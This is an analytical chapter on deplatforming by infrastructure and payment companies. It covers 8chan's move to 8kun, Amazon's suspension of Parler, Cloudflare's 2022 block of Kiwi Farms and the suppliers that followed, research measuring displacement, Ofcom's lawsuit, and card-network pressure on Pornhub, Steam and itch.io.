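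### A supplier cuts off the supplier

8chan disappeared from the web overnight. Brennan said its administrators had taken it down deliberately by blanking its IP address in the DNS, according to Fortune (2019). The Daily Dot wrote that attackers had crashed it. Both accounts may be right if they describe different hours. Blanking the address would have been a sensible way to hide the server during a move.

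By Monday morning the forum was back online behind BitMitigate, the Epik subsidiary that also protected The Daily Stormer. In its terms, BitMitigate promised not to stop serving any customer without a final court order.

The promise lasted a few hours. BitMitigate filtered its customers' traffic on servers leased from Voxility. Voxility had no contract with 8chan and so could not close the forum's account, but when it learned what BitMitigate was protecting, it took back the servers. 8chan, The Daily Stormer and BitMitigate's own website all went down. Epik's registration business kept running because it did not depend on those servers.

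On Tuesday Epik announced that it would not protect 8chan. Macuk (2019), in *Epik reverses course, says BitMitigate will not support 8chan*, quoted the company's stated reason, a concern about "inadequate enforcement and the elevated possibility of violent radicalization". Yet Monster had only just written that the forum did have moderation. Epik also acknowledged that a "critical network provider" had dropped it on Monday, but did not name Voxility or say that this caused the decision. Epik more likely reversed course because it had learned the consequences of serving 8chan than because it had learned something new about the forum.

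Companies such as Voxility earn almost nothing from the disputed site, and many have never heard of it, so complaining to them often works better than complaining to the provider of last resort.

### The return as 8kun

8chan was mostly offline for three months. Brennan and other activists identified and wrote to each company that the Watkinses tried. The British host Zare and the Chinese company Alibaba both dropped the forum before it could relaunch.

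8chan returned on Saturday 2 November 2019 under the name 8kun, with Russian hosts. CBS News' *8chan sputters back to life with new name* reported that Selectel blocked the site the same day, after Brennan and others contacted it. The next host, VDSina, at first referred complaints to Russia's communications regulator, then dropped 8kun on Monday morning soon after a CBS reporter called. The site was back about an hour later. Brennan thought he had delayed the relaunch by more than a month.

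Macuk (2019) reports in *8chan back online under the name 8kun* that VanwaTech, a new company, supplied 8kun with a network meant to work without mainstream providers. VanwaTech's owner, Nick Lim, had founded BitMitigate. Tucows appears to have registered the 8kun name, though it had withdrawn its service from 8chan in August.

VanwaTech also depended on suppliers. It reached the internet through Spartan Host, a company registered in Belfast, which bought its protection against DDoS attacks from CNServers in Oregon. In October 2020 a security researcher, Ron Guilmette, telephoned the owner of CNServers, who claimed to be shocked to learn whom the company was protecting. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that CNServers withdrew the protection within minutes. This took 8kun offline, although three contracts separated it from CNServers.

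The outage was brief. Spartan Host, whose founder said he followed "the law of the land", switched to DDoS-Guard, a company in St Petersburg. Netcraft thought Russian pressure on DDoS-Guard was unlikely. But KrebsOnSecurity found in January 2021 that DDoS-Guard itself relied on an American company's data centres.

The forum survived as 8kun, but without the politics board where the gunmen had posted, and users needed the administrators' approval to create a new board. CREST found that many old users thought 8kun a poor substitute, and that some had moved to Discord and Telegram. CREST saw no attacker use 8kun to post a manifesto or live stream in the site's first year, though users still glorified the earlier killers. The cut-off doesn't fully explain these changes, since the owners also changed the rules. But they did so only after losing their suppliers, and Watkins told Congress in September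 2019 that the forum would return once it had better tools against illegal content. Thompson had argued that committed users would find the forum again, but that there was value in making them look for it.

### Parler and Amazon

Parler was much bigger, with about 2.3 million daily users, many of them supporters of Donald Trump. Some used it to coordinate the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Apple and Google removed its app from their stores. On Saturday 9 January, Amazon, which hosted Parler, told the company that service would end just before midnight Pacific time on Sunday. DW's *Tech giants block "free-speech" app Parler* reported that this left Parler little more than a day to move to a new host.

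Amazon could point to a longer history of complaints to Parler than Cloudflare could with 8chan. It first wrote to Parler on 17 November with two examples of violent posts and had flagged dozens more by January, according to Axios' *Amazon says violent posts prompted Parler shutdown* (2021). Parler had therefore known for almost eight weeks that Amazon was unhappy, but had not been warned that it was about to lose its host. The attack on the Capitol explains why Amazon stopped sending complaints and cut Parler off.

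Parler sued and asked for an order that would make Amazon restore the service while the case went on. To get one, it had to show among other things that it was likely to win. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler had made three claims:

- **Conspiracy with Twitter.** Parler alleged that Amazon had dropped it to help a rival, in breach of antitrust law. Rothstein called the evidence "dwindlingly slight". Parler had nothing to show that the two companies had acted together, and Amazon did not host Twitter's service, so it could hardly have been treating Twitter's violent posts more leniently.
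- **Breach of contract.** Parler said it was entitled to 30 days to correct any breach. The next clause of the contract let Amazon end the service at once if it had grounds to suspend it, and a breach by Parler was one of those grounds. Parler did not deny that its users had broken Amazon's rules. It said only that it was working on the problem, as Eric Goldman's blog's *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* explained.
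- **Interference with its business.** This failed because Parler "failed to allege basic facts" about what Amazon had done improperly, according to SiliconANGLE's *Parler stays offline after judge blocks attempt to reinstate it on Amazon* (2021).

Rothstein also rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making Amazon host "abusive, violent content", according to *Judge denies Parler's request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*. The ruling did not end the lawsuit, but it shows how much DataCell's victory in Iceland had depended on the wording of a contract. Valitor had promised to process payments and could not prove it had grounds to stop, whereas Amazon's agreement with Parler stated the grounds on which Amazon relied.

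After the suspension, two Republicans, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Ken Buck, questioned it in a letter to Amazon on 31 March, whereas Lieberman had pressed the company to cut off a customer in 2010. Amazon Web Services' *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021) said that the company did not discriminate by political viewpoint.

Parler had meanwhile turned to Epik for its domain name and to a Russian-owned service for what *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) called a "bare-bones web presence". By then Epik also served Gab, the conspiracy site Infowars and the video site BitChute. A reporter at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Fortune (2021) that Monster had given extremists a "lifeline". Epik replied that it opposed violence and racism and tried to help such sites fix their problems. Epik later nearly went out of business for reasons unrelated to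 speech. After a financial scandal, registries disconnected it for not paying them, and a new owner bought it for $5 million, according to Domain Incite.

### Where Parler's users went

Parler came back on another host on 25 February, after about six and a half weeks, according to *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had an unusually good chance to measure displacement after the shutdown because they could see what people did across many sites, not only on Parler.

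They used panels run by the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it track their browsing. The panels covered 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 mobile users in the United States. In the raw figures, visits to other fringe sites such as Gab and Rumble rose so much during the shutdown that total fringe activity was higher than before. That alone doesn't prove displacement, since the attack on the Capitol might have driven everyone to such sites.

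The study therefore compared two groups. One had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 (135 people on desktop and 209 on mobile). The other had spent that long on different fringe sites and little or no time on Parler (265 and 387). For each group the researchers measured how far the chance of visiting a site on a given day changed between December and the shutdown, then took the difference:

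effect of the shutdown = change among Parler users − change among the others

Suppose the chance of visiting Gab or a similar site rose by 20 percentage points among Parler users and by 5 points among the others. The 5 points would be due to the general excitement of that winter, and the remaining 15 to the loss of Parler. This calculation is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount had Parler stayed online. That assumption is reasonable because they had moved in parallel during December.

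| Chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe sites together | No significant change | No significant change |

The shutdown emptied Parler, and its users made up for the lost activity on other fringe sites. The groups studied were small, so the estimates are considerably uncertain. The 95% interval for the desktop increase runs from about 6 to 16 points, and a modest net fall or rise remains possible. The study also counted visits, not what people read or wrote, and its list of fringe sites included Telegram, which many people use for ordinary messages. The researchers cautioned that early 2021 was a time of exceptional unrest.

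Even so, it is better evidence than anything available for The Daily Stormer or 8chan, and it suggests that closing one large platform achieves little if similar ones stay open, as several did for Parler's users. Banned individuals may find it harder to move their audience elsewhere. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that bans on single influencers reduced the attention they received.

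Parler returned with stricter moderation. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that users' posts then became significantly less toxic by every measure it used. Users also shared fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience articles, but more links to questionable sources. By then, some of Parler's users had moved to Gab, Rumble and Telegram, where Parler's new rules did not apply.

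## Kiwi Farms, 2022–2026

In the autumn of 2022, the harassment forum Kiwi Farms lost many more suppliers than Parler had, including some of the largest networks on the internet. Parler had taken several weeks to come back on a new host, but Kiwi Farms was never completely offline for much longer than a week. Its case is also the best measured, because researchers at the University of Cambridge had been copying the forum's public posts for years.

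Members of Kiwi Farms collect and publish personal details about people they dislike, many of them transgender, disabled or autistic. Some members then harass these people offline, and some targets have killed themselves. The owner, Joshua Moon, posts as "Null".

Companies had been dropping the forum long before 2022. According to *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023), Visa, Mastercard and PayPal dropped it in 2016, as did hundreds of companies that rent out virtual servers between 2014 and 2019. DreamHost stopped registering the forum's domain name in July 2021, after a software developer whom users had harassed killed himself, but it gave Moon 14 days to find another registrar. None of this reduced activity on the forum. WikiLeaks stopped publishing for a time when it lost card payments, but Moon presumably needed much less money. The earlier cutoffs also gave him plenty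 of practice at replacing suppliers.

### From a false police report to a block

On 5 August 2022 police in London, Ontario, received threats that appeared to come from Clara Sorrenti, a transgender activist who streams on Twitch as Keffals. The message claimed that she had committed murders and was planning more. Trans Safety Network (2022), which sided with Sorrenti, described the threats as false and said heavily armed officers went to her door. She told NBC News that the first thing she saw was a gun pointed at her face, according to Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong*. Making a false report to get armed police sent to someone's home is called swatting. Vu and colleagues attribute the message to a member of Kiwi Farms, apparently based on press reports.

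Police arrested Sorrenti, who later accused them of violating her human rights. People kept tracking her, publishing her personal details and threatening her and her family, and she fled Canada.

On 22 August she started a Twitter campaign, #DropKiwiFarms, to make Cloudflare and other companies stop serving the forum. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) explains that Cloudflare was a good target because no prosecution had stopped the forum, and Cloudflare was powerful enough that losing it would hurt the forum but still free to choose its customers.

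A large DDoS attack hit Kiwi Farms the next day and cut posting by about 35%, but only for a day. A few days later, network providers began discarding traffic addressed to the forum (known as blackholing), which silenced it for two days. The campaign planned a protest outside Cloudflare's headquarters. Cloudflare responded on 31 August with a long policy statement that did not mention Kiwi Farms, then blocked the forum on 3 September.

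### The policy of 31 August

Prince and Starzak divided Cloudflare's products into three groups, with a different rule for each.

When Cloudflare hosts content, meaning that it stores the content itself, it may remove anything illegal or harmful, such as content that incites violence or "discloses sensitive personal information". Much of what made Kiwi Farms notorious would have broken this rule, but Cloudflare did not host the forum.

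For security services, such as protection from DDoS attacks, Cloudflare would cut off customers under US sanctions and content that is illegal in the United States, and would block material in a country if a court there ordered it. Otherwise it would protect everyone. Kiwi Farms was a security services customer, like the overwhelming majority of Cloudflare's customers.

For core internet services, such as DNS, Cloudflare set an even higher threshold for intervening and generally fought even court orders. It cannot easily limit a change in these services to one country, so the strictest country's law would apply everywhere.

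Prince and Starzak defended the rule for security services by comparing those services to a fire department, which should not refuse to save the homes of people with bad characters, and to a telephone company, which does not disconnect customers for saying racist things. They said they had concluded, after talking with policymakers, that the power used to drop The Daily Stormer and 8chan was "not a power Cloudflare should hold".

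The telephone comparison fits Kiwi Farms badly. Campaigners objected to harassment that members organised on the forum, and a telephone company may well act against a customer who uses the line to threaten people. The fire department is a better comparison. Firefighters would still come to a burning house if the people in it had been setting fire to their neighbours' homes, and the police would deal with the arson. But this comparison only works if the police do their part, and in August 2022 the police had gone to the victim's home.

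Cloudflare also had a practical reason to refuse. Copyright holders were asking courts to make it block sites worldwide through DNS, and Prince and Starzak wrote that each voluntary cut-off "weakens our argument" in those cases. On profit, they pointed out that most customers paid nothing. When a site that opposed LGBTQ+ rights bought DDoS protection, Cloudflare donated all the fees to an organisation that supported those rights. Donating the fees would have answered the Anti-Defamation League's complaint in 2017 that Cloudflare took The Daily Stormer's money, but the opponents of Kiwi Farms objected much more to the protection than to the fees.

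### The reversal of 3 September

Prince, in *Blocking Kiwifarms*, announced the block and insisted that the policy from Wednesday still applied. The two texts compare as follows.

| Question | 31 August | 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| May Cloudflare drop a security customer over its content? | No, unless the law requires it | Not for "revolting content alone", but it may act in an emergency |
| Who should decide? | Legislators and courts | Legal authorities, but they had no fast enough procedure, so Cloudflare decided "alone" |
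| Was it right to drop The Daily Stormer and 8chan? | Having done it "doesn't mean we were right" | It would have been appropriate to wait for legal process both times |
| What part does public pressure play? | Cloudflare follows "legal process, not popular opinion" | The campaign was not the direct cause |
| Will Cloudflare do it again? | It makes no promise that it ever will | Nobody should treat the block as a precedent |

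Prince justified the decision by saying that specific threats had escalated over the previous 48 hours into "an unprecedented emergency and immediate threat to human life". He wrote that Cloudflare had been reporting possible crimes to police in several jurisdictions for two weeks, but that the danger was growing faster than the police were responding. The emergency exception therefore seems to require both an immediate danger to someone's life and a police response too slow to deal with it.

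The exception does not strictly contradict the policy, since a threat to kill someone is different from an offensive opinion. Still, Prince and Starzak had not mentioned emergencies on Wednesday, when Sorrenti had already been swatted and fled the country. Cloudflare also decided for itself whether both conditions were met. Prince did not quote or describe any threats in his post, perhaps to protect the people concerned or a police investigation, so outsiders could not check that decision.

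BuzzFeed News reported Moon's complaint that Cloudflare had acted "without discussion" and sent only "a vague suspension notice". Moon added that no law enforcement agency had contacted him about a threat to life. Prince could still be right, because the police could have been investigating users without telling him. But if someone had posted a specific threat, asking Moon to remove it and identify the user would have been an obvious step, and Prince did not mention trying it.

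The exception is also open to abuse, because people who want a forum closed could join it and post threats themselves. There is no sign that this happened to Kiwi Farms, but Cloudflare did not explain how it would tell planted threats from genuine ones.

This time Cloudflare not only withdrew its protection but also showed a block page, with a link to Prince's post, to visitors to any Kiwi Farms address that used its services. On Wednesday he and Starzak had objected that dropping a site leaves criminals to take it offline with DDoS attacks. A block page avoids that objection while the site stays with Cloudflare, but attackers can target the site once it moves to a new provider. Cloudflare could perhaps have blocked only the threads containing threats, although Moon's users could easily have reposted the threats elsewhere on the forum.

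### Was the campaign the cause?

Prince denied only that Cloudflare was acting "directly because of the pressure campaign". In his account, the campaign made the forum's users feel attacked, they became more aggressive, and their threats led to the block. He told The Washington Post much the same, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare blocks trans harassment forum Kiwi Farms following escalation of 'targeted threats'*. If he is right, the emergency and the block would not have happened without the campaign.

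The dates give the denial some support. The campaign peaked on Twitter on 25 August, with nearly 900 tweets from about 600 users, and Cloudflare published its refusal six days later. If Cloudflare had simply given in to the number of angry tweets, it would have done so sooner.

Other evidence gives less support to Prince's account. Vu and colleagues scored the forum's posts with software that estimates how toxic or threatening a text is. Among established users, the average scores jumped two days after the campaign began and returned to normal a few days later, well before the 48 hours that Prince described. The scores show no general escalation at the start of September, but they can't rule out the specific threats, because members were writing about 8,000 posts a day and a handful of serious threats would barely move the average.

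In the campaigners' account, by contrast, the danger came first, and the campaign was a response to the swatting 17 days earlier. Volunteers helped Sorrenti launch the campaign, and they also monitored, reported and archived what the forum's users posted about her. One of them, a contact in Ireland named Murray, told VICE News that the work took perhaps 24 hours a day, shared among several people. Forum users threatened Murray too and published some of her personal information. After the block, Sorrenti said that she and her followers had succeeded in shutting the site down (Sarnia News Today, *London transgender activist succeeds in shutting down controversial website*, 2022).

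The press mostly described Cloudflare as a company under pressure. Chen and D'Anastasio (2022), in *Cloudflare Blocks Site Linked to Hate After Weeks of Pressure*, noted that Cloudflare had hinted only days before that it would keep serving the forum. Fortune (2022) called the decision an about-face. Vu and colleagues went further, writing that technology companies "gave in to public pressure".

The campaign probably mattered more than Prince admitted. Cloudflare had protected Kiwi Farms for years while users harassed people, and it began reporting posts to the police at about the time the campaign started. The campaign seems to have made Cloudflare look closely at a customer it had been able to ignore. The threats it found then gave it a reason to block the site that did not depend on public opinion. It is unclear whether Cloudflare would have blocked the site over the same threats without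 public attention.

Later in 2022 Cloudflare gave a broader reason in *Applying Human Rights Frameworks to our approach to abuse*. Starzak wrote that all three sites Cloudflare had voluntarily cut off had inspired physical harm offline, and that neither the police nor companies able to take more targeted action had effectively dealt with the harm. She presented this as part of Cloudflare's thinking, not a complete test. But this reasoning doesn't require an emergency, and past harm is enough. By that standard Cloudflare could have dropped Kiwi Farms at least a year earlier, when DreamHost did.

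### Thousands of refusals a day

Prince and Starzak wrote that people call on Cloudflare thousands of times a day to end security services over content they find offensive. Even at 2,000 a day, Cloudflare would have received more than 3.6 million requests between the Daily Stormer cut-off in August 2017 and the Kiwi Farms block. It voluntarily cut off three sites in that time.

The true ratio could be very different. Cloudflare did not explain how it counts a request, thousands of people may complain about the same site, and the number of requests was probably lower in 2017. The count of three sites also excludes terminations that Cloudflare ties to legal duties, such as those over child sexual abuse material, and its action against phishing and malware. Even so, Cloudflare clearly refuses nearly everyone who asks it to drop a site for being offensive.

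The number of complaints also can't explain why Kiwi Farms was an exception. Vu and colleagues collected 11,076 tweets from 3,886 users over the whole campaign. In its first days, about 200 tweets a day mentioned Cloudflare, far fewer than the complaints the company says it gets on an ordinary day. Unlike complaints sent through a form, however, tweets are public. Prince and Starzak wrote that most requests never make the news, but all three sites that Cloudflare dropped were in the news at the time, in connection with killings or threats to kill.

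### The companies that followed

Kiwi Farms was still reachable at a Russian address, kiwifarms.ru, after Cloudflare's block. Over the next seven weeks its other suppliers dropped it too.

| 2022 | Company | What it supplied | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard | Protection for kiwifarms.ru | Withdrew its service |
| 6 September | hCaptcha | Tests that tell people from bots | Withdrew its service |
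| 6 September | Internet Archive | Public copies of old pages | Removed the forum |
| 15 September | DiamWall | Protection from DDoS attacks | Withdrew its service |
| 15 September | The .top domain provider | The name kiwifarms.top | Stopped supporting it |
| From 23 October | Zayo, Lumen, Arelion, GTT and Voxility | Transit | Rejected or discarded the forum's traffic, on and off |

(The dates come from Vu and colleagues, whose traffic data suggest that kiwifarms.top actually failed on 6 September.)

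The transit companies were the most surprising. Zayo, Lumen, Arelion and GTT are among the only about 15 Tier-1 networks, which can reach every other network on the internet without paying for the connection. A site's network has to announce its addresses to the networks around it so that they know where to send traffic. A transit company can ignore the announcement, or accept it and then discard the traffic. If every Tier-1 network did either, most of the world couldn't reach the site, whatever host or proxy it used.

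DDoS-Guard and DiamWall both said that moderating their customers' content was not their job. DiamWall added that dropping customers because of public pressure was bad policy, but that the "revolting" content of Kiwi Farms made it an exception. Prince had expressly rejected that reason twelve days earlier. DiamWall later deleted its statement without explanation.

Cloudflare's block also accidentally took down a neo-Nazi group in New Zealand that used the same host as Kiwi Farms.

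On 15 May 2023, after a review, the Greek company Harica announced that it would revoke Kiwi Farms' certificates, which prove that an .onion address on the Tor network is genuine. It cited concerns about harassment and suicides, and gave the forum three days to find another supplier. Its support staff then received threats, as well as one "kind and polite" message pointing out that only two companies in the world issued such certificates. The next day, Harica postponed the revocation so that the police could investigate further. It thus treated having only one competitor as a reason to hold back. Cloudflare had made a similar argument on 31 August 2022 and abandoned it on 3 September.

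### What the Cambridge researchers measured

Vu and colleagues had the forum's entire public history from January 2013 to the end of 2022, which included 10.1 million posts in 48,300 threads by 59,200 active users. To find out where people went, they also collected 525,000 messages from two Telegram channels linked to the forum and 4.6 million posts from its main rival, Lolcow Farm. For visits to six Kiwi Farms addresses, they used estimates from the web traffic company Similarweb. They checked these estimates against 19 million records of their own and found that Similarweb undercounted visits but followed the trend well (correlation 0.83).

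The study compared each day from July until 3 September with each day from then until the end of December. It reported the difference as Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1:

delta = share of pairs in which the later day is higher − share in which the later day is lower

For posts on Kiwi Farms, delta was −0.89, which means that a random day after the block had fewer posts than a random day before it about 94% of the time. Results were similar for threads, daily users and total visits. On Telegram, delta for messages was +0.94. Lolcow Farm showed no significant change, so users seem to have waited on Telegram for Kiwi Farms to return rather than joined its rival.

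This comparison treats everything after 3 September as one event, but the daily figures show the effect of each company's action. Posting fell by only about 20% after Cloudflare's block, since the Russian address still worked. It fell much further when DDoS-Guard withdrew two days later. By 18 September every address had failed, including the one on Tor, and posting stopped. The forum returned on 27 September and ran fairly steadily until Zayo blocked it on 23 October. It came back on 30 October after another week without posts. Cloudflare's block alone therefore did limited damage, though the other companies might never have acted if Cloudflare had not acted first.

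The block also advertised the forum. Searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold around the world and visits jumped for a few days.

By the end of 2022, posts, threads, daily users and traffic were all down by about half. The fall came mostly from people leaving, since those who stayed posted nearly as much as before. Among those who stayed, the most active users, who had written 80% of all posts, went from about 3.5 posts a day to 3, and the others stayed at about 2.

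### Who left and who arrived

The study's most striking figure is that about 87% of casual users left, while half of the core members stayed.

| Group | Before the block | Still posting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Core users, who wrote 80% of posts | 5,159 | 2,529 (49%) |
| Casual users | 52,430 | 6,915 (13%) |
| Newcomers | None | 1,488 |

These percentages exaggerate the effect of the cut-offs. The core and casual users add up to 57,589. Adding the 1,571 usernames that first appeared after the block gives 59,160, exactly the number of people who had posted at any time since 2013. The 87% must therefore include everyone who tried the forum once in 2015 and never came back. Some of the missing core members had probably stopped posting years earlier too. The fall in daily users, about half, is a much better measure of the effect, though elsewhere the study puts the drop in users at around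 30%. Casual users were still probably more likely to leave than core users, since they had less reason to follow the forum from one address to another.

In their first two weeks, the newcomers' posts scored 2 to 2.5 times higher than usual for toxicity and identity attacks. Their scores for threats roughly doubled after the forum's first return on 27 September. These scores gradually fell to the level of longer-standing users. Some newcomers may have been old members with new names. The researchers found 83 returning members by looking for rare usernames that closely resembled old ones, but this method would miss anyone who chose an entirely different name. They thought there were few such people because the forum had made members reset their passwords rather than open new accounts.

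Vu and colleagues also found that the forum became "even more connected", because the number of links between users who had posted in the same thread grew from 137.6 million to 149.3 million. The network seems to include everyone who had ever posted, which weakens this evidence because the total could only go up.

### Were fewer people harassed?

Vu and colleagues couldn't tell whether offline harassment fell, which was the point of the campaign, because they had no police reports or complaints from victims with which to measure it. Half as many posts might mean half as much harassment, but a few committed members can do most of the harm, and they were the most likely to stay. Losing casual readers may also have helped, if they had supplied the audience that made harassment rewarding. The researchers read only public posts, so they would have missed anything that members planned in private.

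There was no similar forum that kept its suppliers to compare Kiwi Farms with, so some of the decline could have had other causes. Those causes probably explain little of it, because Kiwi Farms had grown steadily for ten years and the drops came within days of the companies' actions. It is less clear how long the decline lasted. Vu and colleagues report that after 2022 the forum recovered quickly from further attacks and at some point regained its activity from "before the interruption", but they do not make clear whether the interruption was the 2022 cut-offs or a later attack.

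The campaign's tweets fell below 100 a day within a few weeks and then almost to zero, with no second peak when the forum returned. "Kiwi Farms is dead, and I am moving on to the next campaign," Sorrenti tweeted. Moon kept working on the forum, and between August and December he posted 107 announcements on Telegram, most of them when the forum was in trouble, telling users where to find it and what he was repairing.

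Vu and colleagues concluded that the cut-offs succeeded in hurting the forum but not in closing it. They doubted that anyone could do much better without arresting Moon, the owner, or stopping him some other way. Moon had publicly condemned swatting and other obvious crimes, which made a prosecution difficult. They also thought that European human rights law would require a takedown to be necessary, and that an ineffective one could hardly qualify.

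### Moon builds his own proxy

Kiwi Farms was still online in December 2025, when Yen described how it had survived. His article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) relies heavily on Moon's posts, so some of the account may be Moon's boasting.

Moon had called Cloudflare "a small part of our entire setup" in August 2022, but he spent the next few months replacing it. He made visitors' browsers solve a small puzzle before loading a page, which takes almost no computation for one reader but a great deal for an attacker who sends millions of requests. He put servers in front of the forum to discard obvious junk traffic, and in October he said he had "rebuilt everything from scratch", with the main servers in several countries. In 2023 he named his protection system KiwiFlare and moved towards owning his machines so that no hosting company could shut the forum down.

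It did not work well at first. The forum spent May to July 2023 mainly on Tor, and its return to the open web under a Polish address was unstable.

Prince claimed in 2017 that a site which upset people could not stay online without a network like Cloudflare's. Moon's experience suggests that this is mostly true for a few months, after which the site's survival depends on its owner. Moon had unusual technical skill and was willing to spend years on the problem, and Yen expects most sites could not do the same.

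Moon could not build his own Tier-1 network, so he still needed transit companies. He accused those that blocked him of violating European net neutrality rules and asked users who were their customers to complain. On 14 January 2023 he announced that no Tier-1 network was still blocking the forum. The companies had reversed their decisions quietly, as the card companies had when they ended the WikiLeaks blockade. It is unclear whether the complaints had any effect or the companies merely lost interest once the campaign against the forum ended.

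On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare took down X, ChatGPT and many other sites for several hours. Kiwi Farms stayed up, which delighted Moon. The outage made clear that Cloudflare no longer had any power over the forum, but it is weak evidence of how strong Moon's defences are, because any site that did not depend on Cloudflare stayed up too.

### The British regulator

Prince had called legal process the right way to deal with sites like Kiwi Farms. In 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began demanding information from Kiwi Farms and 4chan under the Online Safety Act, which applies to foreign sites that people in Britain use. That August the companies that run the two forums sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that its demands violated their constitutional rights.

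Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the forums' lawsuit against Ofcom on 15 September 2026, according to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026). Foreign governments and their agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in the United States, except over commercial activity, and Ofcom had been acting as a regulator. Contreras wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment, or whether an American court would enforce its fines. Curcio mentions fines against 4chan, including £520,000 in 2026, but none against Kiwi Farms.

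Collecting a fine from either forum would be hard. The forums told the court that they had "no presence, infrastructure, or operations abroad", so Moon has apparently given up the foreign servers he described in 2022. On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, at some point "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". The forums' lawyer called this an admission of defeat in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026). But Dawes was talking only about money, and a regulator that cannot collect from a site can still act against the companies that serve it.

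Vu and colleagues had considered this possibility in 2023, when the Online Safety Act was still a bill that would let Ofcom ask a court to order technology companies to disrupt a site. They thought that if Ofcom took such orders to each of the forum's suppliers in turn, the process would be much slower than the voluntary cut-offs of 2022, with months between steps instead of hours. Moon has since taken over much of the work those suppliers did, so a court would also have fewer companies to give orders to.

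## Campaigns, sanctions and court orders, 2020–2026

Ofcom would have to go to court before it could make Kiwi Farms' suppliers act. Courts and regulators in Italy and France already issue such orders to infrastructure companies, mostly over pirated sport, and some companies have fought them for years. Infrastructure companies have given in much faster to campaigners and US sanctions.

### Visa and Mastercard leave Pornhub

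On 4 December 2020 The New York Times published a column by Nicholas Kristof about people whose childhood sexual abuse was shown in videos on Pornhub, one of the most visited sites in the world. Anyone could upload videos and visitors could download them, so videos often reappeared after Pornhub removed them. PayPal had stopped serving the site a year earlier. Kristof argued that Visa, Mastercard and American Express could do the same.

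Visa and Mastercard said they would investigate. On 8 December Pornhub restricted uploads to verified users and ended most downloads. Two days later Mastercard ended payments on the site, saying it had found illegal content there, and Visa suspended payments until it had finished its investigation. On 14 December Pornhub took down all videos from unverified uploaders, about 10 million.

The loss of card payments probably explains that last step, because Pornhub had received the same complaints for years without doing anything so drastic. The card networks did not restore service to Pornhub after it acted, though Visa soon allowed payments again on some sister sites that showed only studio productions.

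Pornhub answered that the networks were applying a double standard. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had found 118 cases of child abuse material on Pornhub in three years, while Facebook had reported 84 million on its own service. These figures aren't comparable, because Facebook searched with automated tools and the charity counted what it came across. But Pornhub was right that nobody was asking Visa to stop processing Facebook's advertising payments.

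The cut-off hurt performers more than the site. Pornhub earned most of its money from advertising, whereas performers who sold videos there depended on customers' cards. Visa went on handling payments for the advertising until August 2022, despite twenty months of campaigning. It stopped within a week after a federal judge in California allowed some claims against it to proceed in a lawsuit by Serena Fleites. Videos of her at age 13 had appeared on the site.

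After this episode, Mastercard introduced a general rule in 2021. It required acquirers to make sure that adult sites checked the age and identity of everyone shown in a video, reviewed material before publication and dealt with complaints within seven business days. This was a better use of its power than a sudden cut-off, because a site could read the rule and try to comply. The American Civil Liberties Union still complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2023 that the rule was driving lawful sex workers out of business.

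### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 a much smaller campaign affected thousands of video games. Collective Shout, an Australian group that opposes the sexual exploitation of women and girls, had objected in April to *No Mercy*, a game about rape and incest on Steam, the largest shop for computer games. The developer withdrew the game. The group then looked for similar games and, by its own account, complained to Steam for three months without getting a reply. On 11 July it published an open letter to the heads of Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies.

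Within a week Steam, owned by the American company Valve, had removed hundreds of games. It also added a rule against content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. On 24 July itch.io, a shop for small independent developers, hid all its adult works, reportedly more than 20,000, from search.

The companies gave different accounts of how the demand had reached the shops.

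| Who | What happened | Its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard | Contacted processors and acquirers, according to Valve | It had not evaluated any game or required any restriction |
| Visa | Received the same letter | It does not make moral judgements about legal purchases |
| PayPal's acquirer | Stopped handling Steam payments in many currencies | None in public |
| Stripe, itch.io's processor | Would not support sexually explicit material | Its banking partners restricted it |
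| Valve | Removed the games | Processors had rejected its policy of selling any legal game |
| itch.io | Hid all adult works | It had to protect payments for every creator on the site |

Mastercard said on 1 August, "Put simply, we allow all lawful purchases on our network." Valve replied that it had asked to speak to Mastercard but had reached only the payment processors. The processors had cited Mastercard's rule 5.12.7, which bans transactions that may damage the company's brand.

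Mastercard's and Valve's statements could both be accurate. Mastercard may never have examined a game, because an acquirer that knows the rule and has seen the open letter can work out what to do. Valve's account of the conversations between Mastercard and the processors is second-hand, since Valve did not take part in them. Still, Mastercard's statement left out that a rule against transactions that harm the brand plainly covers some lawful ones too.

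The demand also became broader as it passed from campaigners to payment processors to platforms. Collective Shout had objected to games about rape, incest and child abuse. Steam, which has a large staff and had dealt with its processors for some weeks, removed a limited set of games. Itch.io's tiny team could not review its whole catalogue before it risked losing its processors, so it hid everything with an adult label, including work that nobody had complained about.

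Players organised a counter-campaign using the same method, filling Visa's and Mastercard's phone lines with complaints, and a petition passed 200,000 signatures. The networks issued their statements in response, but neither announced a change to its rules. Within days itch.io had put free adult works back in its search results and started looking for another processor for the paid ones. It needed no one's permission to restore the free works, because they involve no card payments.

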